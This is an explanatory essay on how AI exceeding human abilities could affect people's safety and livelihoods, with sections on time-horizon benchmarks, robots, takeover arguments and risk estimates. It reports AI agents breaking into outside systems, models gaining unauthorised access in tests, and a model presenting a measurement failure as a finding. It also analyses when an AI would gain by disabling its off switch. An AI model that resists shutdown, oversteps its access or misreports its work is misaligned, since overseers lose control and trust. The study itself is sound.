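# Human security and livelihood when AI exceeds human intellectual and physical capacities

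## What keeps people safe and fed, and what machines can now do

Human security is the safety of individual people, rather than of states, from violence, want and the sudden loss of whatever their lives depend on. A livelihood is how a person gets food, shelter and other necessities, whether through wages, property, public payments or the support of others. People have always secured both in a world where nothing else could think or work as well as they could. Employers needed workers, rulers needed soldiers and taxpayers, and robbers and killers faced victims about as strong and clever as themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to change that. It already matches or beats skilled professionals at some kinds of intellectual work, and humanoid robots have started doing a few narrow jobs. Economists, political theorists and AI researchers have all examined what would happen to people's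 safety and income if machines came to exceed them at nearly everything, though usually one part of the question at a time.

### Human security and existential security

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced the concept of human security in its *Human Development Report 1994*. Diplomats had mostly used "security" to mean borders and armies, but UNDP applied the word to people and development. It defined human security as safety from constant threats such as hunger, disease, crime and repression, and protection from "sudden and hurtful disruptions" to daily life at home, at work or in the community. The *Human Development Report 2014* repeats this definition. Because the definition includes disruptions, someone who eats well today but has no dependable claim on next month's food is not secure in UNDP's sense.

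UNDP divided human security into seven components:

- economic security, meaning an assured basic income
- food security, meaning access to basic food
- health security
- environmental security, meaning healthy physical surroundings
- personal security, meaning freedom from violence
- community security, which covers cultures, languages and protection from ethnic conflict
- political security, which covers basic rights and protection from state repression

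These components overlap a good deal. *Human Security*, a summary by the Global Development Research Center (GDRC), warns that damage to one tends to spread to all the others. A family that loses its income, for example, soon has trouble getting food and medicine. The components also reflect an older pairing, freedom from want and freedom from fear. Gasper (2020) traces it to Franklin Roosevelt, who championed both during the Second World War alongside freedom of speech and worship, and stressed that each depended on the rest. In writing about AI, economists tend to work on want and safety researchers on fear.

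People use "existential security" to mean three different things. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses it for a condition in which humanity's risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. In *Sacred and Secular* (2004), the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart use it for the sense that one's survival is safe enough to take for granted, which they use to explain why religion weakens in rich and stable societies. The phrase can also mean a person's actual prospects of staying alive.

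Suppose a woman with a good salary in a peaceful country never worries about survival. She has an undiagnosed aneurysm, and she lives in a decade when a war could plausibly end civilisation. She has existential security as Norris and Inglehart define it, but her own prospects are poor and so are humanity's. If a surgeon finds and repairs the aneurysm but frightens her badly in the process, her prospects improve, she loses her peace of mind, and the danger to humanity is unchanged.

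The word "catastrophe" requires the same care. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it. The paper points out that people could survive, and even prosper materially, while disempowered. An existential catastrophe therefore need not kill anybody, and even a famine that kills millions may not qualify as one. For an individual, the corresponding outcomes are dying, losing one's livelihood, and living well but at somebody else's mercy. Evidence for one of these outcomes isn't necessarily evidence for another. Showing that wages would collapse, for instance, would not show that anyone would starve, since people can also live on property,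 pensions or gifts.

### The supports of an ordinary life

An ordinary person with modest savings and no bodyguard relies on several supports to stay alive and fed. Each has required different human abilities.

- Rough equality of strength deters attackers, and it has required that no person be so far beyond the rest in body or mind that the others, acting together or by surprise, could not hurt them.
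- Wages have required that people can do things employers want done and cannot get done more cheaply some other way.
- Property can feed an owner who does no work at all, but it has required other people to work the land or run the firm, and officials able to enforce the owner's title.
- Political leverage has required that governments depend on what their people can do and can refuse to do, such as paying taxes, serving in armies and staffing offices.
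- Law has required people capable of noticing a breach, judging it and making a penalty stick against whoever committed it.
- Goodwill has required nothing of the person it protects, and only that those who could do harm understand what they are doing and care enough to refrain.

Most people rely on more than one support. A worker who loses a job may still have a vote and savings, and the savings have value because courts recognise them. This overlap is a reason for some optimism, since a single failure rarely ruins anyone. But every support on the list except goodwill depends on human abilities that other people need or have to fear. A machine that exceeded people in those abilities would affect all of those supports at once, so the overlap would offer less protection.

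### Some terms

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and an agent is a model that can use tools and carry out a task over many steps. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all the work people do, including physical work when it controls machines. Many writers use the term for intellectual work only, which leaves out the physical part of jobs such as plumbing. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields. Alignment is the effort to make an AI's aims match what its makers or users want, and an AI is misaligned when its aims differ from theirs. Greater ability does not correct a misaligned AI's aims, and it makes the AI more dangerous.

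Compute is the chips and electricity available to run AI systems. Training another surgeon takes many years, but copying a model costs almost nothing, so a company with one capable model can run as many copies as its compute allows.

### Intellectual work

The best-known yardstick for AI ability uses human working time as its unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them a set of tasks and times them. It sets AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the agent's "time horizon" and β controls how steeply success drops off, the curve can be written as

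P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so the horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that an agent has an even chance of completing. It measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long the agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's standing guide to the measure.

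*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. By May 2026 METR was running out of long enough tasks, and it warned that its set could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the evaluation in November 2026. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a digest of coverage in MIT Technology Review. On the original plot the horizon had doubled about every four months, or grown eightfold a year, and the update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

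AI systems have improved similarly in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school students, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 performed at silver-medal level, but only after people had translated the problems into a formal language that a computer can check. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a model that worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Both solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

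The pace of improvement in AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary spread between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 16 hours into about 7 or about 37.

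The tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be scored by a computer. METR compares the human standard to a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, rather than an employee who knows the code and the customers. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and considerably worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. For these reasons, METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

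Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside their own companies. By Naam's calculation, time horizons projected from benchmark scores, at 80% reliability, were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios deserve less weight than the direction of the gap, because the projections are extrapolations and not METR's direct measurements. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on real assignments from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

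People still have the advantage in work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success over many attempts. This method works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but badly when success is vague or takes years to show, as in choosing a direction for research. The human lead is shrinking, though. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

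Results are similar for tasks closer to an ordinary office job. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of those standards on average in October 2026. The researchers count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and it then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two leading ones, and again none met the standard.

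Epoch's experience suggests how machines take over a job, though Epoch is one small employer and its work is hardly typical of the economy. Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Until a model meets the standard for a task, a person has to check and repair its output; after that, the person can hand the task over. Scores can therefore rise steadily for a long time with little visible effect, and then a lot can change at once.

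### Physical work

Machines have long been stronger than people. More than five million industrial robots now work in factories, the highest total on record, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most of them repeat a fixed set of movements in one place. People still have the advantage of a general-purpose body, which can climb stairs, open an unfamiliar cupboard and switch from one job to another without new tooling. Humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people, are the most direct attempt to match that body.

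Estimates of humanoid robot shipments differ. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, against about 18,500 in all of 2025. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives a slightly lower figure. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese industry body's count of more than 40,000 from China alone. The gap may come from different definitions of a humanoid. The industry body also says the robots have moved past small trials into routine use, but Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that they are on trial factory lines.

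According to IDC, about 70% of the robots went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. Around 30% went into real work, up from about 16% in 2025. By IDC's count, that 30% was some 7,500 machines in half a year, compared with more than three billion human workers worldwide.

The evidence on how well these robots perform comes from a handful of sites, and much of it is from the companies that make them. Agility Robotics told investors that its robot Digit moved about 25,000 totes, the plastic bins used in warehouses, at facilities of the manufacturer Schaeffler with roughly 98% operational accuracy. If the other 2% were failed moves, someone would have had to correct about 500 of them. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots from Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in eleven months. Assuming five-day weeks, that is fewer than 400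 parts a day for however many robots shared the job. This is a crude measure of speed, but the rate is not impressive. Digit has also moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse in Georgia, which Sellers considers a small volume for a large distribution centre.

Dexterity is harder to measure, and the best available hint is which jobs these robots were given. Each robot did one task in one controlled area, handling totes or car parts that are rigid, uniform and arrive in the same place each time. Those jobs are very different from dressing a frail patient or rewiring an old house, where people routinely cope with soft, cluttered or unfamiliar surroundings.

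Price seems to be less of an obstacle than it once was. IDC's revenue figures imply an average of about $29,600 per robot. Putting one to work costs much more. Agility charges employers about $500,000 for a programme to try its Digit robot in their own operations. The consultancy Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in production use in factories or supply chains through 2028, and it thinks purpose-built robots on wheels will do better in busy warehouses for now. Its analyst Abdil Tunca said the technology was "immature" and fell short of expectations on versatility and cost.

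Forecasts of robot supply differ widely. Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla would need at least a year to reach 20,000 Optimus robots a week. That is about a million a year, whereas IDC expects all makers together to ship more than 750,000 a year by 2030. Musk has a stake in the higher forecast, but he also warned that the increase would be slow and "somewhat bumpy". According to Sellers, Tesla does not plan to supply outside customers until about the end of 2027, and it will start with factory work and jobs that are hazardous, monotonous or run day and night.

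## Whether more capable machines would threaten human survival

The fear that machines might displace people is older than computers. In an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler compared the improvement of machines to Darwin's account of evolution and concluded that people were creating their own successors. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC talk the same year, he mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments", but expected people to feel greatly humbled even if that worked.

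In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and argued that the fate of humans would similarly come to depend on superintelligent machines. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the gorilla problem. Humans and gorillas share almost 98% of their genes, as Campanella notes in *Which AI Risks Matter?* (2024), so a fairly small biological difference can lead to a huge difference in power.

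Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Humans decide the fate of other species because of their mental abilities.
2. Machines will exceed those abilities.
3. Greater ability will give machines power over the physical world.
4. Machines with that power will have aims that conflict with human survival.

Gorillas are endangered, but hundreds of thousands are alive, and mountain gorillas have recovered to more than 1,000 because people protect them. The moa, a giant flightless bird, died out within about two centuries of people settling in New Zealand. People hated neither animal, but human dominance made the survival of both depend on what people wanted and how much care they took. Superior ability in machines would therefore show only that human survival depended on the machines. Concluding that humans would die out requires a separate claim about their aims.

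### Where human dominance came from

A lone human without tools or teachers is not a formidable animal. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected cases of capable explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. All 129 men of John Franklin's Arctic expedition died after ice trapped their ships in the 1840s, in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. The sailors were presumably no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they lacked knowledge about clothing, shelter and hunting that no individual could have worked out in one winter.

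Experiments with apes also support this view. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a set of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half and to 106 chimpanzees. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and causes, and much better on problems that involved learning from others or reading their intentions. The timing of human development is consistent with this too. Our species is about 300,000 years old but took up farming only about 12,000 years ago, so it gained most of its power long after its brain evolved.

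On this evidence, humans became dominant through numbers, accumulated knowledge and cooperation at least as much as through individual intelligence. This makes it less likely that one brilliant program could outwit the world, because it would face billions of people with institutions, armies and AI systems of their own.

The argument that more capable machines would threaten human survival could still hold if human dominance comes from shared culture and cooperation, because machines could have the same advantages. A model learns from a large part of what people have written, so it starts with much of human culture. An improvement to the model reaches all of its copies at once, whereas each human child has to learn to read. AI agents can also cooperate without permission. METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents found that they had worked together to break into another company's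 systems. Human civilisation should therefore be compared with a large population of machines that can pool what they know. No such population could match human civilisation today, but the role of culture and cooperation in human dominance doesn't rule out one that could.

### Whether machines will exceed human abilities

Some critics think the phrase "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank minds on a single scale. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. A machine could likewise be worse than humans at several things and still be better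 at the abilities that decide a conflict.

Others have doubted that machines could become that capable. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk first published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answer that human ability is not a natural ceiling. Their main example is the board game Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Bensinger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that they could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

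Go is a favourable example because a computer can score every game, whereas nobody can replay an election or a war. But developers may not need perfect feedback if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an early warning threshold for automation of that research. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR, which had extensive non-public data, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The abilities that Kinniment and colleagues found to be improving rapidly are also the ones most relevant to AI research, which is a further reason to take the premise seriously.

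The two findings make it unsafe to plan as if machines that exceed people at nearly everything were impossible or several generations away, though neither finding shows when such machines might arrive.

### From ability to power

One objection to the idea that more capable machines would threaten human survival is that intelligence does not guarantee power, since many powerful people are not especially clever. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people owe their power mainly to technology. In their view, AI is another technology that adds to human power. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such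 as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, greater intelligence would bring little additional control over politics.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the goal should be to prevent AI from acquiring power. They recommend familiar methods from engineering and computer security, such as monitoring, fail-safes and giving a system no more access than its task requires. They expect companies to be cautious because a firm that gives an important job to an unreliable system will lose money or face a lawsuit.

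Sienicki and Sienicki also reject the idea that advanced intelligence leads directly to extinction. The conditions they examine for a catastrophe caused by an AI acting on its own include autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. A highly intelligent model that can only answer questions on a screen meets few of them. But many of these conditions depend on human decisions, and people give AI agents tools, accounts and long assignments to make them more useful.

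Competition could push armies to give AI more control than they would like. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which human operators at first direct drones from a distance, then gradually lose their role because AI coordinates large fleets much faster. In that part of the scenario, each army hands power to AI to avoid losing to another army that already has, and no machine seizes it.

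People can also grant access by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models.

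Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company didn't identify the fourth case, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, flagging 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as severe. The small number of cases is reassuring, though most of those transcripts probably gave a model no opportunity to break into anything.

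The incidents don't show an AI trying to gain power, but they bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy because the restriction on access failed and nobody noticed for months. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the misconfiguration explained what happened better than misaligned goals did. That explanation may well be right, but it would still leave human error as a way for a capable system to get access that nobody meant to give it.

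Limits on access slow an AI system's ability to turn its capabilities into power, and may stop weaker systems from doing so. How long these limits would hold against a much more capable system depends partly on whether it would work around them. Russell argues that a superintelligent machine would anticipate an attempt to switch it off and act to prevent it. He compares hoping to flip the switch to hoping to beat a champion Go program "just by putting stones on the right squares". The comparison holds only if the machine has both a reason to resist and the means to do so.

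### Machines that still need people

An AI system needs electricity, cooling, replacement parts and somebody to fit them. In its 2024 account of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and traced most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software can work around many faults by shifting the job to other chips, but only while working chips remain. Making new chips requires mines, chemical plants, power stations and some of the most intricate machines in existence. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography equipment for the most advanced chips, has thousands of suppliers, all of which employ people.

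If everyone died tomorrow, AI systems would soon stop running. Power stations would run short of fuel or trip offline with no one to restart them, and data centres would lose power, most of them probably within days or weeks. An AI that planned ahead would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive, since almost any goal would require it to keep running. This protection exists however intelligent the AI is, because it cannot replace a burnt-out electrical transformer by reasoning alone.

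Physical capacity therefore matters separately from intellectual capacity. The protection would end when robots could run the whole chain without people, including building and repairing the robots. Special-purpose machines could do much of the work, so the robots would not need to look human or match people at everything. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robotics companies reach this point by 2029, with robots that mine and manufacture enough to produce more robots. The scenario has humanoids able to do almost any human job by 2027, which looks far too early because few humanoids do real work today and their tasks are simple. Mines and chip plants also take years to build, even if robots do the work.

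Until then, the dependence has three weaknesses as a protection for individuals:

- The machines would need a workforce, not humanity. A technician at a power station would be valuable to them, while a retired teacher in another country might not be.
- It would do nothing for freedom. An AI that needed workers could threaten or pay them, and they would live at its mercy.
- It would deter only an AI that understood the consequences and cared about continuing to run. A system that caused mass death by mistake, or on the orders of a person bent on destruction, would stop working only after the deaths.

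An AI's good behaviour is harder to interpret while it depends on people, because an AI that intended to displace them would also have a reason to cooperate until it no longer needed them.

Critch and Tsimerman describe how the end of this dependence could lead to deaths without any intention to kill, though it would not by itself kill anyone. In their scenario, robots become the main producers and consumers. Landowners in one region after another find solar panels and other infrastructure for machines more profitable than crops. Food runs short, and people who no longer have money or effective votes cannot reverse the change. Most of them starve. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, and it would require governments to fail their citizens almost completely. The scenario links two outcomes that are usually separate, because people die as a result of losing their livelihoods.

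### Why a machine would have dangerous aims

The most obvious difference between humans facing AI and gorillas facing humans is that humans design AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that fears of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Evolution gave people ambition because ambitious ancestors left more descendants, and machines have no such ancestry. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, sees no reason for machines to have instincts such as self-preservation unless engineers build them in.

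The standard reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that many different final aims favour the same intermediate steps. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Bostrom later gave it this name. An AI is more likely to achieve almost any aim if it keeps running, keeps its current aim, and obtains more money, compute and information. It can therefore act to preserve itself even if nobody made self-preservation one of its final aims.

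A simple calculation shows how. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running, and a probability *s* that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.9 × (1 − *s*). If it disables the switch, its chance is 0.9, less some cost *c* for the effort and the risk of getting caught. Disabling the switch is better for the task whenever

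0.9 × *s* > *c*

The inequality holds whether the goal is curing a disease or making paper clips. It also implies that the tendency would be weak when *s* is close to zero, as it is for a short task that nobody is likely to interrupt, or when *c* is very large, as it is for an AI with a strong trained aversion to deceiving or resisting people.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They proved that in certain simplified environments, most possible objectives favour keeping options open, which generally means avoiding shutdown. Their result concerns ideal behaviour across all possible objectives, whereas developers do not pick objectives at random and a trained model is not an ideal planner. Sienicki and Sienicki accordingly treat power-seeking as conditional on the system and its constraints, not as inevitable in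 every capable AI.

Russell proposes to stop giving machines fixed objectives. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, shows why uncertainty about what people want could help. Suppose an AI is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its user, and the user knows which. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Letting the user decide is worth 5 on average, because the user approves the good action and stops the bad one, so the AI does best by deferring to the user. If the AI becomes certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by deferring, and a fallible user might stop a good action. The approach works only while the AI remains uncertain and treats people as a good source of information about what they want.

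Researchers disagree about whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would know better than to cause harm. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of its users' goals without understanding the problems it was causing them. Russell agrees that the program might understand, but says it would have no reason to stop unless its goals included avoiding those problems. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In Russell's example, a self-driving car does not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as its driving improves. Today's language models are usually good at working out what people mean, so scenarios in which machines take instructions absurdly literally now look less likely, but a machine could still understand what people want without being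 motivated to do it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument furthest, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its aims directly. Many different sets of aims could produce the same scores in training but lead to different behaviour later. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for sweet food that they now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would similarly end up with strange aims that people did not choose. In their view, it would have reason to kill people even if it did not hate them, because they would be using land and energy it could use and might build a rival to it. Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Soares,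 call extinction the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods.

The analogy with evolution has a serious weakness. Developers can, to some extent, inspect their models, test them in advance and correct them partway through development, none of which was possible with evolution. They also train models directly on examples of good conduct, so it is reasonable to expect them to get closer to their target than evolution did. It is less clear whether close would be enough. In a forum post titled *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) gave about a 90% probability that current AIs try to do roughly what developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases and, if so, an 80% probability that this will last through early superintelligence. RohanS still thought the risk of existential catastrophe from misalignment exceeded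 10%, because of the rare exceptions. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher in the discussion, disagreed and thought, without much confidence, that most of the danger came from AIs with consistently bad aims.

To threaten human survival, conflicting aims would also have to lead to people's deaths, not just their defeat. Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise that people are spread across the world and can adapt, so anyone arguing that humans would go extinct has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer for an AI that needs the whole planet's resources and regards survivors as possible rivals. Their answer is much weaker for an AI that has limited aims, cares about people even slightly, or gains something by trading with them.

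### How current systems behave

Evidence from existing models is mixed, and people who work closely with them can be both reassured and alarmed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and judged it a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical person. But Hubinger remained very worried about future models.

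Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were safe as of July. It says they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour without anyone knowing. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophe. The company acknowledges that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in August, up from very low in February.

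METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR based this relatively lightweight review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change while Anthropic was checking it.

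METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. Greater ability would be much less alarming if Anthropic's models were safe because their aims were reliably good than if they were safe because they couldn't do enough damage. In the second case, every improvement in ability would reduce the safety margin. A low rating for July 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the risk in 2028.

Researchers don't yet have the measurements that might settle whether more capable machines would threaten human survival. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent at best and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training improved a model's aims or taught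 it to pass the tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months, because nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will suddenly produce much more capable systems.

### Estimates of extinction risk

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The wording evidently affected the answers, and few respondents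 can have had a worked-out number in mind.

Forecasters with good records on other subjects gave much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 "superforecasters" and 80 subject experts. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Good records on other subjects were also not much help in forecasting AI in the short run. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI achieved this by then, but a single question about mathematics does not show that either group was wrong about extinction.

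Individual estimates vary even more. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, as suggesting a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years. They also quote him as saying in April 2024 that the existential threat was "more than 50%", but give no timeframe for that figure.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, estimates the risk for the period up to 2070 and shows the steps behind the estimate, which makes it easier to check. Each probability below assumes that the claims above it are true.

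| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that is highly capable, plans and acts strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned versions that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
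| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The progress of the past two years mostly affects the first row, and making that row certain would raise the original product only to about 8%. The 40% for the difficulty of alignment and the 40% for the final loss of control matter more, and there is little evidence on either. The estimate is also for permanent disempowerment, which people might survive.

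Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many fires, but there are no such records for superintelligent machines, so these figures lack that kind of support. The researchers' survey and the forecasting exercise also predate the current generation of models. The estimates do show that many people who know the field consider the danger too large to ignore, and that neither expertise nor long debate has brought them close to agreement on its size. Someone deciding how worried to be would learn more from asking which of Carlsmith's rows they doubt than from averaging the estimates.

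## Why a stronger party might hold back from a weaker one

An AI whose aims conflicted with human interests could destroy people, rob them, ignore them or trade with them. Philosophers considered a version of this choice long before computers existed, when they asked why strong people ever respect the property of weak ones. Their best-known answer is that no human is strong enough to be safe from the rest. That answer fails if one party is that strong, so economists and lawyers have looked for other reasons for restraint, chiefly the profit from leaving people alive and productive.

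### Equality of power

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), observed that people differ in strength and cleverness, but not by enough to make anyone safe. Even "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", through a secret plot or by joining others in the same danger. Hobbes thought this equality made people dangerous. Two people who want the same thing each have some hope of getting it, so they become enemies. Each then fears the other, and the most reasonable response is to strike first and keep subduing others until nobody left poses a threat. Without a common power over them, people live in a state of war, and farming and trade are pointless because nobody can count on keeping the results.

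Equality also gives everyone a reason to end the war. While it lasts, no one can expect to live out their natural life, however strong or wise they are, since even the strongest are vulnerable when they sleep. Everyone is therefore better off agreeing to give up the freedom to attack, provided the others do the same, and accepting a ruler who will punish anyone who breaks the agreement.

In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that a man of "Power Irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion, though Hobbes thought only God had such power.

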